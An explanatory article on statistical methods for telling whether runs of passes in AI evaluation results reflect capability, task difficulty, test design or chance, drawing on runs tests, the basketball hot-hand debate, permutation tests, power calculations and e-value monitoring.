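# Testing whether streaks in AI evaluation results come from capability or from changing task difficulty

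## What a run of successes can mean

An evaluation of an AI system usually consists of many tasks, each of which the system either passes or fails. Listed in order, the results often contain long runs of passes. A run may come from the system's ability, from easy tasks, from the way the testers ran the test, or from luck. Most of the methods for telling these causes apart are older than modern AI and come from statistics, educational testing, software engineering and a long debate about streaks in basketball.

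In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles from four competitions. It used 35 of the puzzles and gave the model ten attempts at each. The model succeeded in all 350 attempts.

The model is certainly good at these 35 Cybench puzzles. If each attempt were independent and had a 95% chance of success, the chance of 350 successes in 350 attempts would be about 1 in 60 million. At 99.8% per attempt, it would be about one in two, so the record doesn't show whether the model is flawless or only very good. The model did less well on other security tests. On CyberGym, where it has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, it scored 0.83 over 1,507 tasks with one try at each. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges. It also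 tested the model on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, completing 22 steps on average. These results differ because the tasks differ, since the model is the same. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the best current models.

### The basic terms

An *outcome* is the result of one attempt, either a pass or a failure. A *run* is an unbroken series of identical outcomes, so the record pass, pass, fail, pass contains three runs. A *streak* is a long run. The *success probability* is the chance that a given system passes a given task on one attempt under stated conditions, such as the tools and time allowed. *Difficulty* is the property of a task that lowers the success probability of systems of a given ability. An analyst has to estimate difficulty from something other than the outcomes being tested, because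 otherwise every failure would prove that the task was hard and every streak that the tasks were easy.

Outcomes are *independent* when knowing some of them does not change the chances of the others. Assuming independence is often wrong. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with five trials from each of 50 categories of crash. These 250 trials gave less evidence than 250 independent trials would have, because almost every successful one relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic then removed the two bugs and repeated the test.

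A *null hypothesis* is the default explanation that an analyst tries to reject with data. For streaks, it is usually that outcomes are independent and that the probability of success changes only with task difficulty.

### Level and clustering

People who argue about streaks often confuse a high success rate with *clustering*. Successes cluster when the record has more long runs than independent outcomes with the same success probabilities would produce.

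A system that passes 95% of equally hard tasks, each independently of the last, has long runs of passes without any clustering. Once a run has begun, each further task has a 0.05 probability of ending it, so runs average 1/0.05 = 20 passes. About one in twenty runs reaches 60 passes, without any change in the system.

Now suppose a system passes ten tasks, fails the next ten, and repeats this pattern through 100 tasks. Its success rate is a mediocre 50%, yet a pass follows a pass nine times in ten. If each outcome were independent with a 50% chance of passing, only about 4% of 100-task records would contain even one run of ten passes. Clustering this extreme should lead an analyst to look for what changes every ten tasks.

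The same confusion arises when tasks get longer. If a task needs N steps and each is independently correct with probability p, the chance of getting them all right is pᴺ. Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes 1,023 steps with ten disks and 1,048,575 with twenty. At 99% accuracy per step, a system would solve the six-disk version (63 steps) about half the time and the ten-disk version almost never. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that ordinary language models do well up to five or six disks and then drop to zero. A constant error rate per step is enough to produce that drop. The paper's system, MAKER, completed more than a million steps without a mistake. For even a 50% chance of that, independent steps would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats pᴺ only as a baseline,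 because an agent can recover from an error and because dependence between steps can push the true figure well above or below it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested 18 models on prompts that most people find easy, grouped in families of four related prompts. The top five models passed 96% to 98% of prompts on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when all four attempts at a family had to succeed. If the attempts were independent, models with those single-try rates would pass all four 85% to 92% of the time, so multiplication accounts for most of the drop. The drop matters to anyone who needs all four attempts to succeed, but it is weak evidence of clustering.

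A single success rate hides whether an agent behaves the same way from one attempt to the next, as Narayanan argues in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Narayanan found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability here covers consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

### Five explanations and their predictions

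A single noticeable streak of passes in a record of 200 mixed outcomes could have at least five explanations, and several may be true at once.

A run of successes can be due to chance, meaning that the probability of success was the same during the streak as outside it. In that case, randomly reordering the results will often produce streaks just as long, and the model will do no better than usual on the tasks after the streak.

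A run of successes can mean that the system has **high ability**, with a high success probability on all tasks of this difficulty. In that case, we would expect few failures anywhere in the record and continued success on new tasks that are equally hard. High ability alone does not explain why a streak starts and stops where it does. If a system has a 70% success rate overall, an analyst who claims that a streak of twenty successes in the middle showed its "real ability" needs to explain why it did worse before and after.

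**The tasks in that stretch may have been easier.** If so, other systems should also do unusually well on them, and the streak should disappear once the analyst adjusts for difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time when they monitor the training of a model and 25% of the time when they write the software that serves one, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If outcomes are independent at those rates, ten passes in a row are about 100,000 times as likely in a stretch of monitoring tasks as in a stretch of software-writing tasks. A log that happens to group its monitoring tasks together could therefore show a streak even if the agents' capability stayed the same.

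Finding a fair measure of difficulty is the hard part. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports results for an agent that used a DeepSeek model to answer questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. The agent succeeded on 279 of the 287 tasks that it finished within 20 actions (97.2%) and on 24 of the 170 that took it 61 to 100 actions (14.1%). These figures don't show that the shorter tasks were easier, because the length of an attempt depends on the agent as well as the task, as the paper points out. An agent may take many actions because it has already made a mistake, so an analyst who adjusts for length may be adjusting for failure itself.

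**A test that changed with the results.** Testers may choose the next task based on earlier results (an *adaptive test*), or stop when they like the results. The streak should then match the testing rule. A tester who stops at the first run of ten passes will always have a record that ends in ten passes, and a system with a 70% success probability reaches that point after about 115 tasks on average. Task selection can also shorten streaks. Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This removes the prompts that every model passed on all four tries, so runs of success on their benchmark should be shorter than when the same models answer simple everyday questions.

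**A change in the system or its service.** The system may change while the name on the record stays the same. An update or a new setting should shift results on all kinds of task from one point in time, whereas the effect of easier tasks follows those tasks wherever they are in the order. But if the content of a request decides which model answers, a change of system also follows the tasks and looks the same as a change in difficulty. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. In the system card, its report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic describes one that triggers a fallback to an Opus model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering them, and gives a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark. Only a log of which model gave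 each answer would distinguish such a change from a change in difficulty.

An agent can also change as it works, for instance because its earlier mistakes stay in the text it reads before its next step. This is one source of *serial dependence*, which means that the chance of passing the next task depends on earlier outcomes even when difficulty is held fixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, whose edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The drop could occur because the agent gets stuck in its own errors, or because the first failures tend to happen on hard files, where later edits are also likely to fail. The paper grants that task difficulty may explain part of such findings. It also reports that in pooled data on predicting which attempts will fail, nearly all the comparisons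 behind the reported accuracy were between attempts at *different* tasks. Within a single task, early in an attempt, the predictions did little better than guessing, which is another reason to suspect that difficulty plays a part.

### Ten in a row out of 200

Chance is the explanation that people most often underrate. If a system has a 70% chance of passing each task, independent of the others, the probability that it passes ten tasks the analyst named in advance is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, which would be mildly surprising.

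The chance of a run of ten or more *somewhere* in 200 tasks is a different quantity. Write q(n) for the probability that the first n tasks contain no run of ten passes. For n below 10 this is 1, and q(10) is 1 − 0.7¹⁰. After that, the first run of ten is complete exactly at task n only if the last ten tasks were all passes, the task just before them was a failure, and no run of ten had occurred earlier still. Hence

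q(n) = q(n − 1) − 0.3 × 0.7¹⁰ × q(n − 11).

A spreadsheet that applies this rule down to row 200 gives q(200) = 0.165, so the system has about an 84% chance of at least one run of ten or more. Its longest run is more likely than not to reach twelve.

So a streak of ten picked out of such a record afterwards is almost no evidence, because the record was more likely than not to contain one. The chance of finding one rises steeply with the success probability, from 9% at a success probability of 50% to over 99% at 80%. It also rises with the number of records searched. Among twenty unrelated systems that each pass 50% of tasks, the chance that at least one has a run of ten is about 85%, and people will talk about that system. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing the stretch in advance or by judging the whole record, for example with the runs test, which counts all the runs in it.

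### The hot hand, and how people read AI streaks

Most methods for this problem come from the dispute over the "hot hand" in basketball, the belief that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky studied the shooting records of the Philadelphia 76ers, then free throws, where no defender interferes and the distance never changes, and then a controlled shooting experiment. They found hits and misses to be independent and called the hot hand an illusion. In 2018 Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the standard comparison was biased. In a short record, the share of hits among shots taken right after a streak of hits is, on average, lower than the player's true rate. Equal success after hits and after misses is therefore a sign of a hot hand, and their reanalysis of the original data found significant streak shooting.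 Later studies have had mixed results, and the effects they found tend to be small and limited to a minority of players. AI evaluation presents nearly the same difficulties, since players choose their shots, as testers choose tasks, and defenders respond to a player who keeps scoring.

The 1985 paper was also about the people who watch streaks, and *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) extends that subject to AI. It reports an online experiment with 900 participants and preregistered hypotheses and tests. Every participant saw the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures. One group learned that the outcomes were an AI model's predictions of stock prices, another that they were a human forecaster's, and a third that they were rolls of dice against a fixed but unknown threshold. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on success on the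 ninth outcome.

The design happens to separate the level of success from the clustering of successes. The experimenters varied the level by pairing each sequence with its inverse, in which every success becomes a failure and vice versa. They varied the position of the streak, while keeping the number of successes the same, by pairing sequences with their mirror images, so that four successes in a row came either early or late.

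Participants responded strongly to the tally. The share who counted on the next outcome was higher after mostly successes than after mostly failures, by 56 percentage points in the AI group, 61 in the human group and 30 in the dice group. The analysis covers 810 people, after excluding the fastest and slowest 5%. The paper places AI between humans and dice. The gap between AI and dice is well supported, but the gap between AI and humans is less certain because it appears in a regression and not in the simpler registered test.

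The order of successes and failures mattered much less. In the dice group, late successes lowered the share who expected another success by about 14 percentage points. This is the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that a failure is due. In the AI and human groups, the average shift was close to zero. In the regression, however, the AI group also showed a slight expectation of failure after late streaks of success, with no detectable difference from the human group. An analysis that was not preregistered suggests that, for AI and human sources, mainly participants who scored low on statistical and reasoning questions expected such reversals.

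Participants showed no hot-hand belief about the AI, at least over eight stock predictions. The AI group used the number of successes and nearly ignored their order, which is sensible if outcomes are independent and the success probability is fixed but unknown. The dice group did this less, although it had the same reason to, since many successes suggest a low threshold. It is harder to tell whether people read *too much* into the AI's number of successes, because the experiment recorded yes-or-no choices and not how likely participants thought a success was. Participants also didn't know how hard each prediction had been, so they couldn't distinguish an easy stretch from a skilful one.

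## Testing a pass/fail sequence for runs when the tasks are alike

The participants in that experiment saw only sequences of successes and failures. To test such a sequence for clustering, an analyst has to know where it came from, and especially whether it lists the outcomes in the order they happened.

### What the log must contain

Many evaluation programs run dozens of tasks at once, each in an isolated environment with a fresh copy of the system. Tasks run this way can't influence one another, so any streaks in the list of results have another source. An alphabetical list puts tasks from the same collection next to each other, and those tasks may be similar. In a list sorted by finishing time, failures tend to come at the end, because a stuck agent often uses all its allotted time.

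An analyst can sort this out only if the log has the following for each attempt:

- Start and finish times, which give the order of execution.
- The session, meaning which attempts shared a conversation, a memory or files. One outcome can affect the next only if something carries over between them, so a streak that spans two separate sessions is no sign of such an effect.
- The attempt number. Ten attempts at one very hard task, side by side in the list, make a run of ten failures.
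- A difficulty label that someone assigned before the test, on other evidence than these outcomes.
- The rule for choosing the next task and for stopping.
- Infrastructure errors, such as a crashed server, under a code of their own. If the program records them as failures, an hour's outage looks like a streak of failures.
- The model that gave the answer, because some services pass requests on to a different model.

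The analyst should decide how to treat infrastructure errors before seeing the results. Leaving them out is usually right, unless the AI system itself caused the error, for instance by filling the disk.

### Counting the runs

The simplest case to test is a single session in which one system works through equally hard tasks in order. An invented log of 60 tasks, for example, has 36 passes, 24 failures and 20 runs. The *runs test*, devised by the statisticians Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz, checks whether 20 is a small number of runs by comparing it with the number that would be typical if every order of the 36 passes and 24 failures were equally likely.

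A new run starts wherever two neighbouring outcomes differ. Write n₁ for the number of passes, n₀ for the number of failures and N for the total. In a random order, two given neighbours differ with probability 2n₁n₀/(N(N − 1)). There are N − 1 pairs of neighbours, and the first run needs no change to start it, so the expected number of runs is

μ = 1 + 2n₁n₀/N,

and the variance is

σ² = 2n₁n₀(2n₁n₀ − N) / (N²(N − 1)).

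For the 60-task log, 2n₁n₀ is 1,728. This gives μ = 1 + 1,728/60 = 29.8 expected runs and σ² = 13.6, a standard deviation of about 3.7. The observed 20 runs are about 2.7 standard deviations below the expected number (z ≈ −2.7). The number of runs in a record of this length is roughly normally distributed, so a count this low would occur about 0.4% of the time if the order of passes and failures were random. Too few runs are a sign of clustering, while too many would be a sign that passes and failures alternate more than expected by chance.

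So chance would not often produce a log this clustered. The runs test can't show why the results cluster. The calculation assumes that all 60 tasks are equally hard, and if they aren't, the order of easy and hard tasks might be enough to produce the clustering.

The test also needs both passes and failures. Claude Mythos Preview's 350 straight passes on Cybench form a single run in any order, so they contain no information about clustering.

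### The pass rate after a streak

Most people who believe in a streak mean specifically that the system does better right after several passes. The obvious check is to calculate the pass rate on all tasks that came right after k passes in a row. For k = 1, if the 60-task log starts with a pass, the system passed 26 of the 36 tasks that came after a pass (72%) and 9 of the 23 that came after a failure (39%).

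Even when outcomes are independent, the expected value of this rate is below the overall success probability in any record of fixed length. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) found this bias in the basketball studies and, in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, call it *streak selection bias*.

Three flips of a fair coin are enough to produce it. Call heads a pass (P) and tails a failure (F). The eight possible records are equally likely:

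| Record | Outcomes right after a pass | Pass rate after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| FFF | none | undefined |
| FFP | none | undefined |
| FPF | F | 0 |
| PFF | F | 0 |
| FPP | P | 1 |
| PFP | F | 0 |
| PPF | P, F | 1/2 |
| PPP | P, P | 1 |

The average over the six records that have a pass rate is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair. Exactly half of the eight outcomes in the middle column are passes. The bias comes from calculating a rate for each record and then averaging the rates. PPP has two outcomes after a pass, both passes, but it gets the same weight in the average as PFF, which has only one outcome after a pass, a failure.

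Longer streaks make this worse. When a failure follows a streak of k passes, the streak is over and none of the next k tasks can qualify for the calculation. When a pass follows, the very next task qualifies as well. Passes after streaks are therefore concentrated in a few records that have many qualifying tasks, while failures are spread over records that have few. For 100 tasks, a success probability of 0.5 and k = 5, the expected pass rate after a streak is about 0.35. An analyst who finds a rate of 50% in such a record and concludes that streaks make no difference has overlooked a gap of 15 percentage points. (It would still be weak evidence, because only about three tasks in such a record come after five passes.)

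The pass rate after k passes in a row is biased downwards and the rate after k failures is biased upwards, so comparing the two roughly doubles the bias. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, simulated records of 100 independent outcomes with a success probability of 0.5. On average, the rate after successes was lower than the rate after failures by 1 percentage point for k = 1, 3 for k = 2, 8 for k = 3 and 18 for k = 4. A test that doesn't correct for this bias is too cautious, so it misses much of the real clustering. For k = 4, the uncorrected test raised false alarms only 1% of the time, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

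The bias in the success rate after a streak of passes is much smaller for systems that rarely fail. Ritzwoller and Romano approximate it as p(1 − p⁻ᵏ)/n for n tasks, success probability p and a streak of k passes. With 100 tasks, a 90% success probability and k = 3, the bias is a third of a percentage point. The success rate after three *failures* is nearly useless for such a system, because its record usually contains no three failures in a row.

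### Shuffling the record

A *permutation test* accounts for the bias, so the analyst doesn't have to calculate it and subtract it. The analyst first computes a statistic on the real record, such as the pass rate after three passes in a row minus the overall pass rate. A program then shuffles the outcomes 9,999 times and computes the same statistic after each shuffle. The *p-value* is the share of all 10,000 records, including the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the real record's.

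The shuffled records have the same length and number of passes as the original, so the statistic has the same bias in them. If the statistic averages 35% after shuffling, the test compares the original record's value with 35% rather than 50%.

The logic of a permutation test goes back to an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) uses it as the opening example. A colleague of Fisher's said she could taste whether the milk had gone into the cup before the tea. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a person who can't taste the difference gets all of them right with probability 1/70. This calculation assumes only that every arrangement is equally likely under the null hypothesis. For the same reason, a permutation test on a pass/fail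 record has the right false-alarm rate at any length, with any statistic. Conversely, Ritzwoller and Romano proved that for independent outcomes with an unknown constant success probability, any test whose false-alarm rate is exactly right has to be a permutation test.

The number of runs is simple enough that its p-value can be found by counting the possible orders instead of sampling them. Of all the ways to arrange 36 passes and 24 failures, 0.57% have 20 runs or fewer, so the exact p-value for the 60-task log is 0.57%, a little higher than the 0.4% from the normal curve. This p-value applies if the analyst was looking only for clustering from the start. An analyst who would also have reported too much alternation should double it.

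A small p-value is evidence against the whole null hypothesis, which includes the assumption that the success probability never changed. If the easy tasks all came first, a shuffling test will usually find clustering, because shuffling treats those tasks as if they could have come in any position.

When a log covers several sessions, the program should shuffle the results within each session separately and average the statistic over sessions. Otherwise, a system that simply did better in one session than in another would appear to have streaks.

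### Twenty-six basketball players

The dispute over the hot hand shows how much these details can matter. In the controlled experiment by Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky, 26 players from Cornell's teams shot from a distance at which each hit about half the time. All but three took 100 shots. On average they hit 49% after three hits in a row and 45% after three misses, a difference well within the range of chance.

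But a player with a constant 50% chance would show an average difference of −8 percentage points over 100 shots. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure for this bias, the average difference rose from +3 to +13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the gap between the best and the median three-point shooter in the NBA was 12 points in the 2015–16 season. After the correction, the difference was positive for 19 of the 25 players with usable data, and statistically significant for five of them. Permutation tests gave similar results.

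Ritzwoller and Romano replied with a joint permutation test of all 26 players, in which they shuffled each player's shots separately. They also tested each player individually.

| Streak length k | Corrected difference in points (Miller and Sanjurjo) | Joint p-value (Ritzwoller and Romano) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not given | 0.146 |
| 2 | 5.4 (standard error 3) | 0.040 |
| 3 | 13 (standard error 4.7) | 0.004 |
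| 4 | 10 (standard error 6.9) | 0.072 |

The joint test is fairly strong evidence that at least one person in the sample shot in streaks. But after correcting for having tested 26 people, Ritzwoller and Romano could consistently reject independence for only one of them, labelled Shooter 109 in the data. He missed his first nine shots. Shortly afterwards he hit 16 out of 17, missed 15 out of 18, and then hit 16 in a row. Without him, only the joint test for k = 3 remains significant at the 5% level.

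They conclude that the evidence in this experiment is confined to Shooter 109, which seems a little too strong. His corrected difference for k = 3 is 56 points, which matches one player in Miller and Sanjurjo's table. Leaving that player out lowers the average only from 13 points to about 11, but it removes most of the statistical certainty.

The more important part of the reply is about *power*, the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. Ritzwoller and Romano considered a scenario they regard as generous to the hot hand. Half of all players are streaky, and a streaky player's chance of hitting rises by 3.8 percentage points after a streak of hits and falls by as much after a streak of misses. A change of 3.8 points is half the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of NBA field-goal percentages. None of the four controlled shooting experiments they examined had adequate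 power to detect this effect if it sets in after three shots. So these experiments can't show whether ordinary players have a hot hand of a realistic size. Even without the bias, the 1985 paper's failure to find the effect would have been only weak evidence against it.

### How many tasks a test needs

AI evaluations have the same problem, often with fewer outcomes. Ritzwoller and Romano give a formula that an evaluator can use for planning. Suppose a system passes half its tasks overall, but with probability 0.5 + ε after a pass and 0.5 − ε after a failure. The analyst compares the two pass rates, looking only for clustering, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. To detect the dependence with a probability of 80%, the test needs about

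n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 2ε)²

tasks, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Success probability after a pass / after a failure | Tasks needed for 80% power | Power with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | about 40 | 99% |
| 60% / 40% | about 155 | 64% |
| 55% / 45% | about 620 | 26% |
| 52.5% / 47.5% | about 2,500 | 13% |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many tasks. With 100 tasks, an evaluator would miss a ten-point gap about three times in four, so finding no significant streaks in a benchmark of that size is very little evidence that streaks are absent. Reporting the smallest gap the test could have detected would be more useful. For CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, that gap is about six percentage points, but this figure applies only if the system worked through the tasks in sequence and something carried over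 from one to the next.

These figures also hold approximately at other overall pass rates, because if results are independent, the variance of the difference between the two rates is about 1/n for any probability of passing. The approximation gets worse when failures are very rare.

Basketball researchers can't ask a player for 5,000 shots in identical conditions, but AI evaluators can start the same system afresh as often as their budget allows. The formula depends on the total number of tasks, so fifty sessions of 50 tasks are about as informative as one session of 2,500 if the dependence is equally strong in every session. If only a share ζ of sessions is affected, ε in the formula becomes ζε, so detecting dependence that occurs in a quarter of the sessions takes 16 times as many tasks as detecting it when it occurs in all of them.

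The number of tasks needed also depends on the streak length k used in the test. If dependence begins only after three passes or three failures in a row, the test needs four times as many tasks as the table shows even with k = 3, the best choice in that case. With k = 1 it needs sixteen times as many. But a large k is not a safe default, because few tasks come after long streaks. If dependence begins after a single outcome, a test with k = 3 needs four times as many tasks as one with k = 1.

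Miller and Sanjurjo preferred k = 3, partly because one hit is only a weak sign that a player is in a hot state, and partly because people tend to perceive a streak from the third event. An evaluator should choose k based on what might cause the dependence. For example, k = 1 fits if a wrong answer might stay in the agent's context and mislead it on the next task. If the agent might instead drift slowly between better and worse states, a larger k makes more sense.

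In either case the evaluator has to choose k before looking at the results. The joint p-values for the Cornell players run from 0.004 to 0.146 depending on k, so an evaluator who chose k afterwards could have reported strong evidence or none. An evaluator with no good reason to prefer one k can use the largest standardised result across several values of k as the statistic. Computing the same maximum in every shuffled record ensures that the permutation test accounts for having tried several values.

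### When many systems are under test

An evaluator who tests many systems and reports the most striking one needs to take the same care. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 40%, and with 26 tests it is 74%.

Ritzwoller and Romano used a step-down procedure with Šidák thresholds. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With s systems, the smallest p-value has to be below 1 − 0.95^(1/s). If it is, the analyst tests the next one with s − 1 in place of s, and continues until a p-value is not below its threshold. For 26 players, the first threshold is about 0.002. Shooter 109's p-value of 0.0001 for k = 1 is well below that.

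The 60-task log's p-value of 0.0057 is convincing if the evaluator tested only this system. If the system was the most clustered of twenty, the p-value is above the first threshold of 0.0026, so the result is not significant. Among twenty systems with no tendency to cluster, the chance that at least one would have a log this extreme is about 11%.

The Šidák thresholds assume that the tests are independent. Systems that ran at the same time on the same servers may share an outage, which would cause a streak of failures in each of their logs. Dividing 5% by the number of systems gives a slightly stricter threshold that is valid under any dependence between the tests.

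When the evaluator only needs to know whether any of the systems is streaky, a joint test is better because it combines evidence that is too weak in any single log. But rejecting the joint hypothesis does not show that the system with the longest streak is streaky.

### Checking while results come in

Everything so far assumes the analyst fixes the length of the record in advance and tests it once. In practice, people check results as they arrive. Someone who runs an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find clustering in close to one in five records that have none.

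In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) constructed a test for binary sequences that remains valid however often the analyst checks the data. A sequence is *exchangeable* if every reordering of it is equally probable. Shuffling relies on this assumption. Independent outcomes with a constant success probability are exchangeable.

Their test is an *e-process*, a running score that measures the evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected score is at most 1 whenever the analyst stops, even if the results influenced the decision to stop. The score is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against exchangeability at odds that are fair or worse. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that the score *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. An analyst who rejects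 exchangeability when the score first reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, without having to set a schedule or a final length in advance.

The score is a ratio. In the denominator is the probability of the record under the constant success probability that fits it best. In the numerator is the probability of the record according to a forecaster who predicts each outcome from the one before. After a pass, the forecaster looks at all earlier tasks that came after a pass and predicts another pass with probability

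(passes among them + ½) / (number of them + 1).

After a failure, the forecaster does the same with the tasks that came after a failure. It gives the first outcome probability ½. The numerator is the product of these predictions. If knowing the previous outcome improves the predictions enough, the forecaster does better than the best constant probability and the score grows exponentially.

On the 60-task log, the final score is about 0.45 if the log starts with a pass and 0.67 if it starts with a failure. Both are below 1, so they give no evidence of clustering, although the single test at the end gave p = 0.0057. The scores are lower because this method allows checking at any time. Its forecasts start with no data and are based on two probabilities estimated from a short record, while the denominator is calculated from the whole record. If the pass rates after passes and after failures each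 stayed the same as in this log, the score would reach 20 after about 150 tasks.

Continuous testing for exchangeability is hard partly because the standard tool cannot detect violations of it. That tool is a nonnegative score whose expected value never rises from one step to the next under the null hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues proved that when the null hypothesis is exchangeability, every such score can only stay the same or fall, whatever the data. Their e-process can rise because it meets a weaker condition, which limits only the expected score at the moment of stopping and is still enough to control false alarms.

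The test can miss patterns that depend on more than the previous outcome. If a system kept passing two tasks and then failing two, the next result would be a pass half of the time after either outcome, so the score would fall towards zero despite the perfect pattern. Versions that predict from the last two or more outcomes can detect such patterns, but they need more data.

The test can also reject exchangeability when outcomes are independent but the success rate changes. In one simulation, Ramdas and colleagues drew 5,000 independent outcomes with a success probability of 10% and then 5,000 with 40%. After the change, the evidence against exchangeability grew to the equivalent of a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. An update to the system or a switch to easier tasks halfway through an evaluation could set off the test in the same way.

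There are other ways to bet against exchangeability. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) takes outcomes two at a time. When a pair contains one pass and one failure, both orders are equally likely under exchangeability, so repeatedly predicting the order correctly is evidence against it. *Betting on Moments* (2026) belongs to a family of methods that score how unusual each new observation is compared with earlier ones, then bet on patterns in those scores.

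An evaluator who knows in advance when they will check the results, say after every 100 tasks, may not need an e-process. Medical trials have long used *group sequential* designs, which set a stricter threshold for each planned check so that the total false-alarm rate stays at 5%. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* notes that these designs can be more powerful than an e-process when the schedule is fixed. The e-process is for open-ended monitoring, where nobody knows how long the record will get or when someone will want an answer.

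Monitoring many systems continuously requires protection against false alarms from both repeated checks and multiple tests. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) describes one solution. Dividing 1 by the highest score a system has reached so far gives a p-value that remains valid at all times, and the analyst can then apply a standard correction for multiple tests. With twenty systems and a total false-alarm rate of 5%, the first system flagged would need a score of about 400. An evaluator who can accept a small share of false alarms among the systems reported as streaky can use a less strict method called e-BH. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) applies this method, which controls the expected share of false discoveries no matter when the analyst stops.

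Scores from independent records can also be multiplied. *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) does this across basketball players, using a different kind of score, because one player's shots provide little evidence. With the score of Ramdas and colleagues, multiplying would hide the evidence in short logs. Twenty separate systems with logs like the 60-task one would have a combined score of 0.45²⁰, which is practically zero, while a joint permutation test of the same logs would give overwhelming evidence of clustering.

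## How the order and mix of tasks create or hide streaks

The 60-task log has 20 runs, about ten fewer than a random order of its passes and failures would give on average. The first 30 tasks were easy, and the system passed 27 of them. The last 30 were hard, and it passed 9. A system that always had a 90% chance of passing an easy task and a 30% chance of passing a hard one, whatever its earlier results, would average about 19 runs if it got all the easy tasks first. The change in difficulty can therefore produce this much clustering without any change in the system's capability.

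### Three orders of the same tasks

Let Xₜ be the outcome of task t, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let pₜ be the probability of passing it. Suppose that outcomes are independent given difficulty, so earlier outcomes don't help predict later ones once the difficulty of every task is known. The chance of passing both task t and task t + 1 is then pₜ × pₜ₊₁. Over a long record, the average product of neighbouring outcomes therefore equals the average product of neighbouring success probabilities, and the average outcome equals the average success probability.

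The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together and low together. Hence

Cov(Xₜ, Xₜ₊₁) = Cov(pₜ, pₜ₊₁).

Dividing this covariance by m(1 − m), where m is the overall success rate, gives the pass rate after a pass minus the pass rate after a failure. If outcomes are independent given difficulty, that gap depends only on how the tasks are arranged.

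The same steady system can take the same 60 tasks in three different orders:

| Order | Pass rate after a pass | Pass rate after a failure | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All easy tasks, then all hard tasks | 75% | 38% | 19 |
| Easy and hard tasks in turn | 45% | 83% | 40 |
| Random order | 60% | 60% | 30 |

(The pass rates are those for a long record, without the small streak selection bias.)

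Suppose a system passes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and the evaluation has equal numbers of each, so the overall pass rate is 60%. Three-quarters of the passes then come from easy tasks. If the tasks are grouped in long blocks by difficulty, the next task is nearly always of the same kind, so the pass rate after a pass is about ¾ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.3 = 75%. If easy and hard tasks alternate, the next task is always of the other kind, and the rate falls to ¾ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0.9 = 45%. A runs test on a typical alternating record would find significantly *more* runs than expected by chance, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that a success makes the system perform worse on the next task.

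Even if easy and hard tasks alternate in blocks of only five, the gap is still about 22 percentage points. The spread in difficulty matters more than block length because the gap grows with the square of the spread. With success probabilities of 55% and 65% instead of 30% and 90%, even long blocks would produce a gap of only about one point.

The outcomes can therefore also hide a slow change in the system itself. If all tasks are equally hard but the system drifts between a 55% and a 65% chance of passing, the gap is again about one point. By Ritzwoller and Romano's formula, an evaluator would need more than 50,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

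When tasks are in random order, the success probabilities of neighbouring tasks are unrelated. If every task is a random draw from a mix that a system solves 60% of the time on average, the outcomes look exactly like those of a system with a 60% chance on every task. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) relied on this when they assumed that each basketball shot was a random draw from the player's usual shots, some harder than others. Bocskocsky, Ezekowitz and Stein (2014), in *Heat Check*, found that this assumption fails, because players who have been doing better than expected then attempt harder shots.

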